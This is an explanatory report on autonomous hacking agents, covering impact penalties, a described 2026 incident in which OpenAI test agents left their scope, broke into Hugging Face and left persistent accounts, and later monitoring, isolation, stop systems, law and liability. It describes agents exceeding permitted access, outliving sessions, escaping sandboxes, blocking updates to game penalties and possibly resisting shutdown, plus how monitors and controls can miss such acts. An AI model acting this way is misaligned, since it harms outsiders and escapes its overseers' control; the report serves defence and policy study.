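If the baseline is the network's starting state, which is the obvious choice, the agent can be penalised for irreversible changes that other people make. People change a network all day, and if staff try to install an update they can't undo, the agent can keep its penalty down by blocking it. Krakovna and colleagues warn about this incentive.

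A designer can instead use the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted as the baseline. The baseline then includes the staff's update, so the agent gains nothing by blocking it. But *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) points out that such an agent might rescue a vase, collect its reward and then dispose of the vase, because the vase would have broken without the agent. A defending agent could treat a server the same way. Suppose it earns 10 points for saving a server from an attacker, then loses 0.2 points for every step the server survives. After 50 steps the penalties cancel the reward (ignoring discounting), so the agent would score higher by collecting the 10 points and then wiping the server.

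Both papers therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the server is safe, it would survive if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalised for leaving it alone. This comparison works less well for delayed harm. If a disabled component causes harm only when its users restart their machines next week, the simulator has to predict that harm when the agent acts.

The choice of d matters too. Relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues' measure, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* proposes penalising any change, up or down, in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. That would discourage an agent from collecting administrator passwords it doesn't need, since they increase what it can do. But it would also discourage the agent from gaining the access it does need,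 which is most of a hacking agent's job.

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures in small grid puzzles. Their own combination avoided the bad incentives that simpler ones created. A computer network is much more complicated than these puzzles, and neither measure can detect harm to something the simulator leaves out. For such harm d is zero, so no λ is large enough to penalise it, as in the worked example of the two methods.

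Since July 2026, OpenAI has been adding a looser kind of penalty, in which models that judge behaviour lower the reward for unsafe actions during training. Because a judging model contains some information about the world outside the simulator, it may detect harm that nobody included in the scoring rules. It may also miss harm, as OpenAI's grader did when it marked answers correct after a model had got past a government website's access controls.

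Testing for this kind of harm is difficult because a test must show both that the agent caused damage and that it completed its task. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases in which a coding agent completes a harmless task but causes damage on the way, such as deleting unrelated files. Earlier tests mostly measured whether harm occurred, and often could not show whether the agent had also done its job. Both matter for the selection claim, because training on success reinforces harmful methods only when they succeed.

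### Fewer permissions and shorter runs

Restricting an agent's actions and targets mainly limits spread. It also helps a little with selection, since training can't reinforce a method the agent can never carry out. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two such tools. Progent grants each request only the access it needs, and POLAR blocks requests whose effects would be hard to reverse.

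An agent can get around such restrictions through anything it is allowed to use. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access in July, but they could use a package server that did. A list of approved targets has a similar gap, because an agent can stay on an approved machine and still harm outsiders if that machine distributes software to them.

Requiring human approval for irreversible steps slows an agent where its speed does the most harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a filter can catch a harmful sentence after a model writes it, but nothing can "unfilter" a deleted file or a sent email. If 1% of its steps were irreversible, an agent working at GPT-5.5's pace in ExploitGym would ask for approval about three times an hour, which one person could easily handle.

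The 1% is hard to recognise because the same action can have different consequences on different machines. Restarting a service, for example, may be harmless on a test machine but impossible to undo on one that controls a furnace. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a mode in which a second model checks requests that need elevated permissions, then blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this checker would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the July incident. That is encouraging, though a single missed action could still cause damage.

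Relying on the agent to ask the user would be worse. *Small agents should know what their tools do* tested several trained versions of small agents on tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant, and none learned to ask.

Time limits reduce the number of actions an agent can take before somebody checks on it, which helps human monitors keep up and helps contain damage. The July incident offers some support for this, since agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. But ending a run doesn't remove what the agent leaves behind. Agents left notes, credentials and a persistent user account on the package server, and later agents continued from where they had stopped.

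Stop mechanisms also help with the problem of speed, but they are much easier to build for an agent in a laboratory than for one that a state has released into an enemy's network. For a released agent, the IAPS report on highly autonomous agents suggests either a hidden trigger known only to the operator or a separate monitoring program that travels with the agent and destroys it if it detects a problem. The operator may be unable to reach the agent to use the trigger, and an adversary who discovers the trigger can use it too. The monitoring program works without contact, but no person checks its judgement. IAPS would set it to shut the agent down when in doubt, accepting that some missions would fail needlessly. The report adds that these methods are immature.

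### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's first response. OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The halt was partial, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes it as a pause in some aspects of training. The largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August.

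Much of the later work went into isolation, to limit spread. OpenAI now requires risky code to run inside separate virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster. The strictest rules cover all hacking-related work and the Astra models. OpenAI rated the first Astra model "Critical" in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes new offline environments that the company tested by having its strongest models attack them. The findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks meant to be isolated. It is much better for OpenAI to find these routes itself, but such testing can't show that none remain.

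Offline environments are the safest place to train an agent, but they contain no strangers' systems unless somebody builds imitations of them, so the agent's score is unlikely to reflect harm to outsiders. Some agents also need the live web for their work, as the one that broke into the Medicare portal did.

To catch problems quickly, the new monitoring uses detectors that inspect the model's internal activity for every piece of text it generates and pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

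To carry out the pause, the company built a central stop system. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts output if the system itself goes down.

The 35 seconds are the least important part of the delay. At the July agents' busiest pace at Hugging Face, one action every 11 seconds, agents would take about three more actions in 35 seconds, but about 330 in an hour if the alert and the decision each took the full 30 minutes. An hour is still much shorter than the five and a half hours OpenAI took on 19 July. OpenAI has since removed the human decision from one important case. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes an automatic halt when monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

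That halt would be useful. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that another agent had reached the internet from a training sandbox.

It is less clear whether the new rule would have changed the 27 June decision to let the hacking test continue. Under a rule to "pause unless the alarm is false", staff would have stopped the test only if they had understood that an alarm with a known cause can still be true.

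OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview published on 18 November, brings these measures together. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company had by then concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration. Most of the evidence that its other changes work comes from OpenAI itself.

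### Limiting the damage to everyone else

These precautions do not protect a hospital from an agent whose developer did not take them. The hospital's own defences have to work regardless of who built the agent, and most of them predate machine learning.

Network segmentation divides a network into parts with few connections between them, so it addresses spread. Suppose 75,000 vulnerable machines sit in 100 segments of 750, and each infected segment goes on to infect m others on average. If m is below 1, the outbreak dies out after reaching about

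$$\frac{1}{1-m}$$

segments. With m at 0.5 that is two segments, or 1,500 machines. With m at 0.9 it is ten segments, or 7,500 machines, and at 1 or above the outbreak may reach nearly everything. Segmentation therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but its benefit falls quickly as shared services and shared passwords accumulate. The package server at OpenAI was exactly such a shared service.

Staged updates limit the spread of a bad update by sending it to a few machines before the rest. If CrowdStrike had stopped its faulty July 2024 update after it reached 1% of the 8.5 million machines it eventually crashed, only about 85,000 would have gone down. Staging also delays good updates, which is dangerous when an attacker is already using the flaw an update fixes. A malicious update could also be designed to stay inactive until the trial period ended.

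An organisation can verify packages by checking that they come from their stated publisher and that nobody has altered them. It can also mirror packages by keeping its own copies. A mirror would have protected many developers from the left-pad disruption, because their copies would have survived the removal. Verification would have helped less against Shai-Hulud, which used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions from developers' own accounts. A mirror that held back new versions for a week would have helped more, because the second wave was detected after three days. But a mirror is itself a component that many systems share. OpenAI's package server was a mirror, and on 9 July an agent replaced a trusted piece of test software on it. The company is now isolating, restricting or replacing such services.

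Backups can undo some damage that would otherwise be permanent, though they don't prevent it. This matters when an agent finishes before anyone can react. The npm registry, for example, restored the left-pad package from a backup. An organisation has to test its backups by restoring from them, and keep at least one copy where an intruder with administrator control can't reach it. Even a good backup can't undo the theft of data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October, lists underfunded maintenance and recovery among the problems that have persisted for decades.

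For a utility, the last resort is to run the plant by hand. Manual operation doesn't depend on the attacked software, so no agent can disable it remotely. But it needs enough people on site who still know how to do it, and their jobs are easy to cut when there have been no recent attacks. A fallback also usually keeps a service going at reduced capacity, so it limits the harm but doesn't prevent all of it. The NHS trusts that went back to pen and paper during WannaCry kept working, but the health service still had to cancel thousands of appointments.

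### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Automation lets defenders find and repair flaws faster. An agent cannot exploit a flaw that has already been fixed, however quickly it works. Finding flaws has become cheap. The systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge spent an average of $152 per task. IAPS cites a 2024 comparison in which an automated penetration tester matched an expert with over 20 years' experience, taking 28 minutes where the expert took 40 hours.

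Repair is slower, partly because maintainers first have to write or accept a fix. The systems in DARPA's contest repaired only 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, so an automated fix is not always available. When one is, volunteer maintainers have limited time to check it.

Organisations then have to install the fix, which can be slow because a hospital, for example, can't always switch off its medical systems to patch them. IAPS cites industry figures from 2024 in which organisations took 55 days to fix half of their critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting, while attackers began exploiting newly disclosed flaws after five days on average. If organisations patch at a steady proportional rate, the share still exposed after t days is $2^{-t/55}$, which is 94% on day five.

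Finding flaws faster can make systems less safe for a while, because attackers learn where to look when a flaw is published. OpenAI describes the present as a brief "defender's window" in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. That advantage goes mainly to organisations that can install fixes quickly. IAPS expects the market to serve these organisations and argues that governments and charities will have to pay for tools that help the rest, such as software that checks whether a patch will break anything.

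### Delay, defend, detect, disrupt

IAPS arranges its proposals against highly autonomous agents in four layers, on the assumption that no single measure will reliably stop them.

| Layer | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Slow the spread of the ability to malicious groups | Protecting model weights; giving vetted defenders access first |
| Defend | Make targets harder to break into | Automated repair and penetration testing; safer AI-written code |
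| Detect | Notice an agent early | Decoy systems; sharing information about agents' behaviour |
| Disrupt | Weaken or stop an active agent | Cutting off its computers, money or network access |

Delaying measures give the other defences more time. A leading model's weights, the numbers that training produced, often take up terabytes, so capping how much data can leave a data centre makes them slow to steal. At 20 gigabytes a day, stealing two terabytes would take 100 days. But open-weight models are not far behind leading models on hacking tasks, so these measures may give defenders months rather than years.

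Detection would help reduce the risk that agents outrun human monitoring, and decoys have some early experimental support. In one test that IAPS cites, autonomous attackers spent about 90% of their commands on decoys, though more capable agents may learn to recognise decoys. Nobody has yet found a reliable signature that distinguishes an agent from a human intruder, and IAPS acknowledges that one may not exist.

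Disruption measures are meant to limit an agent's spread once it is loose. Cloud companies could check customers' identities more strictly and suspend accounts, and internet providers could discard an agent's traffic. An agent running on stolen or distributed computers would be harder to cut off. IAPS also considers feeding an agent inputs designed to confuse it, but calls this a speculative moonshot.

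By the report's own account, many of its measures "remain largely theoretical or untested", especially against agents this capable. The layers also overlap less neatly in practice than they do in a table. Several of the strongest disruptive measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, would also cut off everyone else who uses it.

### When the defence does the damage

A defence that can stop an attack running at machine speed has to act before a person has examined the evidence. It will sometimes cut off a legitimate service, much as some of the simulated defenders wiped machines at every step.

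How often this happens depends on the number of alerts, the share that are false and the number of people available. If A alerts arrive each hour and each takes m minutes to check, an organisation needs

$$\frac{A\,m}{60}$$

reviewers. Suppose a large hospital group gets 200 alerts an hour, each takes three minutes, and 2% are real attacks. It needs ten reviewers and has four, who can check 80 alerts an hour. Suppose also that every response takes one service offline and that reviewers never make mistakes.

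| Arrangement | Real attacks answered in the first hour | Legitimate services cut off in the first hour |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every response | 1.6 of 4 | 0 |
| The system acts after five minutes unless a person vetoes it | 4 of 4 | about 118 |
| The system acts at once | 4 of 4 | 196 |

Requiring human approval for every response protects the services but lets the queue grow by 120 alerts an hour. After five hours, 600 alerts are waiting, and a new one waits seven and a half hours for a reviewer. Under the veto, the four reviewers have no time for 60% of the alerts, so the responses to those run automatically after five minutes. That delay can also be too long, since the fastest criminal intruders of 2024 moved beyond their first machine in less than a minute.

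Hiring six more people would make the veto work in this example, but only until the number of alerts doubled. Better sorting helps more. If a model discarded enough false alarms to leave 60 alerts an hour, three reviewers could check them all. Hugging Face caught the July intrusion with the help of such a model. But if the model discards a real attack, nobody reviews it.

An organisation also doesn't have to choose one arrangement for everything. If p is the probability that an alert is real, H the harm that an immediate response would prevent and C the cost of cutting off a legitimate service, acting at once is worthwhile when

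$$pH>(1-p)C$$

With p at 2%, H has to be more than 49 times C. Pausing a research job wastes some of a laboratory's computing time, so OpenAI can reasonably let its system stop models automatically, even when the fault is in the stop system. Disconnecting an intensive care unit's monitors may kill a patient, so a person should decide, even if that gives an attacker a few more minutes. Between these extremes, a system could isolate a single office computer for ten minutes automatically but need a person's approval for anything wider or longer.

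However, an attacker who knows the rule can exploit it. If harmless traffic that resembles an attack is enough to make a hospital's defences disconnect its servers, an agent can take the servers offline without breaking into them. An agent trained only to take its opponent offline would earn the same reward either way.

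## Rules for states, laboratories and operators

The law of armed conflict already forbids much of what worries people about hacking agents, but it applies only during armed conflict. It does not cover most espionage, most crime or any laboratory test. Weaker rules apply in those cases: voluntary norms between states, national approval procedures, duties on AI developers, and ordinary liability for harm.

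### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main rules on attacks are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as binding custom.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only military objectives. An operator can give an agent a list of approved targets, but the agent can stay on the list and still disable a system that civilians also use. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also prohibits methods whose effects the attacker can't limit. To comply, an operator would have to restrict the agent to methods whose reach is known, or build a limit into the agent, as Stuxnet's developers did with its sabotage. A weapon that spread like NotPetya would probably break this rule, regardless of its first target.

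Proportionality prohibits an attack if the civilian harm it "may be expected" to cause would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The commander has to judge this beforehand, which is awkward when the agent chooses its method afterwards. One could average over the methods it might choose:

$$E[H]=\sum_m p_m h_m$$

where $p_m$ is the chance that the agent uses method m and $h_m$ is the civilian harm that method does. Suppose tests suggest that an agent uses a harmless targeted method 95% of the time, and otherwise disables a shared component, doing 50 units of harm. The average is 2.5 units. If the commander thinks the target is worth at most 10, the operation passes, yet one operation in twenty will do five times the acceptable harm.

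The law has no such units, and lawyers have not settled how a commander should treat a small, known chance of a very large harm. It is safer to assess each method separately. The commander approves the targeted method, and the agent does not need approval for every step but must ask before using any method that nobody has assessed.

The duty to take precautions applies most directly to the choice of methods, where attackers must take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. An agent whose training reward ignored harm to outsiders may pick a destructive method when a careful one would have worked. A commander who knew how the agent was trained and used it anyway would struggle to show that the precautions were adequate. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm will be excessive, so someone needs to be able to see what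 the agent is doing and stop it. Attackers who use a "cyber dead hand", which acts after its operators have lost contact, can't meet that duty unless the agent itself can judge whether the harm will be excessive.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to review new weapons for legality. If an agent keeps learning after its review, the policy it uses is no longer the one the lawyers examined. The state would have to stop the training before the review or repeat the review after each significant update.

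### When lost data counts as damage

Most of these rules protect civilians from "attacks", which the protocol defines as acts of violence. Bombing a server room qualifies, but states disagree about whether disabling a server without physically damaging it does too.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by experts at the invitation of a NATO-backed centre in Estonia, is the best-known attempt to set out how international law applies to cyber operations, though it is not legally binding. Most of the experts thought that a loss of function counts as damage if restoring it requires replacing physical parts. Some would also have counted a loss that requires reinstalling the operating system. A majority thought that data is not an "object", so deleting it is not damage in itself.

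France took a broader view in 2019. It treats an operation as an attack if the target can no longer provide its service, even temporarily, as long as the victim has to do something to restore it, such as reinstalling a network. Israel took a narrower view in 2020. It treats an operation as an attack only if it is expected to cause death, injury or physical damage, and it regards only tangible things as objects, whereas Norway treats data as an object. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes these rules, regards disabling a computer as an attack, whatever method the attacker uses.

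These differences matter when military and civilian systems share code. Suppose an agent disables a software library that a military headquarters, a hospital and a payroll company all use, and each needs a day to reinstall it. France would probably count the hospital's and the payroll company's losses as civilian damage. Israel would count the hospital's loss if patients were likely to be hurt, but probably wouldn't count the payroll company's. A commander could therefore find the operation proportionate under one view and disproportionate under the other.

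The protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, including those that are not attacks, but this duty is much vaguer than the rules on attacks.

### What the United Nations norms leave out

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on eleven norms for states' behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on states to follow them. The norms are voluntary, but they apply in peacetime, when most cyber operations take place.

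Under one norm, states should not conduct or knowingly support activity that breaches their legal obligations and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure". Under another, they should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain, which includes shared code, and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden harmful functions.

The word "intentionally" leaves out the accidents that this report is about. A state whose agent shuts down foreign hospitals while pursuing a military target can say that it didn't intend the harm. That claim would be less credible after a second accident, or if the state's own tests had predicted the first.

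Under the norms, states should also not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. Many governments think international law already requires states to take reasonable care to prevent this, but others, including the United States, have doubted that such a duty is binding in cyberspace. Even if it is, states need only take reasonable measures, and nobody has established what those are for a laboratory testing a hacking agent.

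### Who approves an American operation

President Obama signed the secret directive PPD-20 in October 2012, and it leaked in June 2013. It required the president's specific approval for cyber operations reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", including loss of life, serious property damage, serious economic harm to the United States, or retaliation against it. The directive also warned that even subtle operations could affect places other than the target.

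Approval under PPD-20 depended on a forecast of side effects, which software such as Project IKE was later meant to supply. The directive's list of consequences counted economic harm only if it fell on the United States, so similar harm to a bystander abroad had to qualify in some other way, for example as property damage.

President Trump replaced PPD-20 in August 2018 with a memorandum, NSPM-13, which is still classified. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, said in 2020 that the memorandum allowed the president to delegate well-defined authority to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations. Delegation makes approval faster, but fewer departments get to object. A diplomat or commerce official might know which allies depend on the target's software when a military planner doesn't.

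The March 2026 strategy supports agentic AI for disruption as well as defence. Just Security reads it as a shift towards treating autonomous agents as instruments of policy in their own right. But the strategy's promise to adopt agents quickly doesn't establish who must approve an agent or what evidence that person should see.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review some new weapons. Both its 2012 and 2023 versions exclude autonomous cyber capabilities. The directive may therefore require a review for a drone that selects its own targets, but not for an agent that chooses which networks to disable. The law of armed conflict and the separate approval rules for cyber operations still apply to such an agent.

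The article in Just Security proposes filling the gap by requiring executive-level authorisation and a documented risk assessment for high-risk operations that use highly autonomous agents, as is already required for covert action. This is a think tank's recommendation and has no legal force. It is a good one because it would record a named person's judgement before the agent starts. However, the assessment would draw on the same tests and simulators as the training, so it could overlook the same third parties that the training did.

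### What developers already owe in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models posing "systemic risk" to test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes such risk when a model's training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. These requirements took effect in August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

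A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how a company can comply. Every signatory must assess risks that include cyber offence and loss of control, and the code sets deadlines for a first report. The table compares these deadlines with those in California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, and in a bill now before Congress.

| Rule | Kind of incident | First report due |
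|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | "Covered incident" | 15 days |

These reports go to governments, so a victim may learn nothing from them unless an official passes the warning on. In the Medicare case, OpenAI emailed the agency 29 days after recording the breach.

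The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army's agent falls outside it. It largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market as well. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release, so it may well have been exempt. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, also took part.

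*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, recommends that the EU develop a strategy for monitoring agents in real time, invest in AI defences, and depend less on American models. As an example of the problem with this dependence, it cites a US export-control directive that required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, which in practice meant disabling both models for every customer.

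Hugging Face's experience in July supports the point about dependence, because commercial models refused to do much of the analysis of the attack. But the recommendation would make another common proposal, tighter control of model weights, harder to carry out. If Europe builds or hosts its own leading models, more organisations will hold weights that somebody could steal.

Dubber and Lazar urge governments not to give capable models to proxy groups and ask researchers to weigh the risks before publishing weights or training code. They argue that somebody could rebuild an agent from leaked weights alone. These appeals have no means of enforcement.

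### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models and cut off users. In a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown.

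The bill covers systems that were trained with more than $100 million worth of computing, are offered to others, and earned their company at least $500 million in the previous year. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, which over 25 days would equal the $500 million revenue threshold.

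Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", even though the breach that prompted it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill defines red-teaming as happening "in a controlled environment", so that exclusion arguably stopped applying once the agents reached a third party's servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would surely rely on that phrase.

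The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is a less obvious problem. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes it as a risky action that the developer didn't intend. The bill's narrower wording refers to a system pursuing a *goal* that its developer or operator didn't intend. An agent that disables a shared library to beat its assigned opponent is using a method nobody intended, but it is pursuing exactly the goal it was given.

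Such an agent might still fall under one of the bill's examples, like disobeying instructions in a context involving critical infrastructure. Otherwise the harm would count only if it included at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Replacing "goal" with "goal or method" would close much of this gap, but it would also cover many trivial cases unless the drafters added a threshold for harm.

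Semafor raises the practical objection that a capable model may resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Resistance matters less when the company controls the servers, because it can shut them down whatever the model does. Copies on other people's machines are a harder problem, because an order to the developer wouldn't stop them.

Reporting delays also limit what the bill can do. The agents' activity at Hugging Face lasted about 46 hours, but a company could take 15 days to report a similar incident. The secretary could act sooner after learning of it another way, but the power would be most useful against an agent still running weeks later.

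At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, because otherwise it will have to be reintroduced. Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would, as introduced, bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. One of its sponsors later summarized a version that would let states keep stricter laws, but no revised text had followed.

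### A ban or narrower prohibitions

The most direct rule would be a treaty banning autonomous cyber weapons, but Dubber and Lazar doubt that it would work. These weapons are cheap and deniable, and they give small states unusual leverage. Verification is difficult because once a state shows its exploits to an inspector, the other side can fix the flaws and make the exploits worthless. Code also spreads more easily than uranium. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and criminals were soon using them. Dubber and Lazar add that a ban would not restrain criminals or rogue states, and might make defenders complacent.

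The complacency argument is the weakest of these, because a government can sign a treaty and still fund its hospitals' defences. The verification argument is much stronger and is the main reason to look for narrower rules.

A ban on attacking certain targets doesn't require inspectors to find hidden code, as a ban on possession does, because the victim of a violation will usually notice it. Working out who was responsible is slow but possible. The White House blamed Russia for NotPetya eight months after the attack. The article in Just Security calls a blanket prohibition unlikely to succeed and proposes limits on targets instead. States would promise not to use autonomous agents against nuclear command systems, and would affirm that existing norms on critical infrastructure and civilian targets apply to agents.

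A ban on hacking nuclear command systems with these agents is the most promising place to start. Every nuclear power would be in danger if an agent's mistake looked like preparation for a first strike, so each has a selfish reason to comply. A ban covering critical infrastructure is harder to achieve, because some states value the ability to threaten it.

A state could also accept a rule about how it builds an agent. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines is a precedent. It prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. A similar rule for software would prohibit releasing an agent that can copy itself unless it shuts down soon after losing contact with its operator. This would rule out the cyber dead hand, and investigators could check captured copies for a working timer.

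An hour was short enough for a drifting mine, but a program that doubles every ten minutes would have become 64 copies by then, so the limit would have to be shorter or cover copying as well. An agent trained to survive a defender's efforts might also learn to remove its own timer, which a mine can't do. The operators who most want to avoid contact with their agents, to preserve deniability, would be the least willing to accept the rule. Even so, the rule directly addresses the most dangerous design, and a careful military loses little by following it.

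### Washington and Beijing

Rosen and Kraprayoon (2026) argue in *Cyberwar's New Frontier*, an April article in Foreign Affairs, that governments need technical defences and clear lines of responsibility before hacking agents spread. According to a summary by Lara Translate, a translation service, the article proposes that the United States and China agree to ban autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure, report major incidents, and share crisis-management tools. Criminals won't abide by such an agreement, as the summary notes, but it could still help if it kept the two strongest states from making the mistakes that would be hardest to contain.

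The two governments' agreement in September was much more modest, setting up a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the arrangements have no enforcement or verification and aren't arms control. Lonergan compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were meant to make accidents less likely to escalate.

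That may be about all that is possible for now. *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) observes that the two countries can't yet agree on which AI risks are most serious, and argues that they can cooperate without trust or consensus. But as of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

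A channel also helps only if somebody knows there is something to report. For nearly eight days in July, OpenAI didn't know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were. If the victim had been a Chinese state laboratory, American officials would have had nothing to report until long after the attack ended. They could then have used the channel to explain that the attack was an accident, but Beijing might not have believed them.

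### Who pays when a test harms a stranger

American law gives a fairly plain answer to Schneier's question of why the authorities had not charged OpenAI. The main hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional access to a computer without authorisation. A jury convicted Robert Morris under it in 1990, and an appeals court upheld the verdict because he had meant to get into other people's computers, even if he hadn't meant to damage them. OpenAI's staff apparently intended neither the access nor the damage. Many of the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that they were out of scope, but an agent isn't a legal person, and no settled rule treats a model's reasoning as its developer's intent.

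A victim can sue under the same statute, but would face the same problem of intent, and the statute rules out claims for negligently designed software. That leaves ordinary negligence. American judges sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a precaution was required if

$$B<P\,L$$

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose pausing a hacking test for a week costs $2 million and a break-in at another company would cost $50 million. The developer should pause if the chance of a break-in is above 4%. Before any warning, it might reasonably put the chance lower. After an alert that agents were using a shared server as a route to other machines, like the one OpenAI received on 27 June, that would be much harder to defend.

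A negligence claim would face other obstacles. Courts are often reluctant to award compensation for financial losses when nothing physical was damaged, and much of Hugging Face's cost was staff time and forensic work. A developer could also argue that others who contributed should share the cost, including the Modal customer who left an application open to anyone.

Strict liability would remove the need to prove that a developer was careless. Courts apply it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, where whoever does them pays for the harm even after taking every precaution. Testing a hacking agent with its safeguards off is a plausible candidate, since the developer chooses the risk and the outsiders who might be harmed get nothing in return. Strict liability would also give the developer a financial reason to consider harm to outsiders, including harm that regulators had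 not anticipated. The main objection is that it might discourage the safety tests that reveal dangerous abilities. A narrower version could apply only when an agent leaves its test environment, so that a well-contained test would create no extra liability.

Europe's new product liability rules would be of little help to a company in Hugging Face's position. They make producers strictly liable for defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim, and a model that never left the laboratory was probably never placed on the market.

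Victims of a hacking agent run by a state are worse off, because governments are generally immune from lawsuits in foreign courts. After NotPetya, the drug company Merck's insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023. By then, the insurance market Lloyd's of London had begun requiring its cyber policies to exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks, so bystanders harmed by a future attack may be unable to recover their losses from either the state or an insurer.
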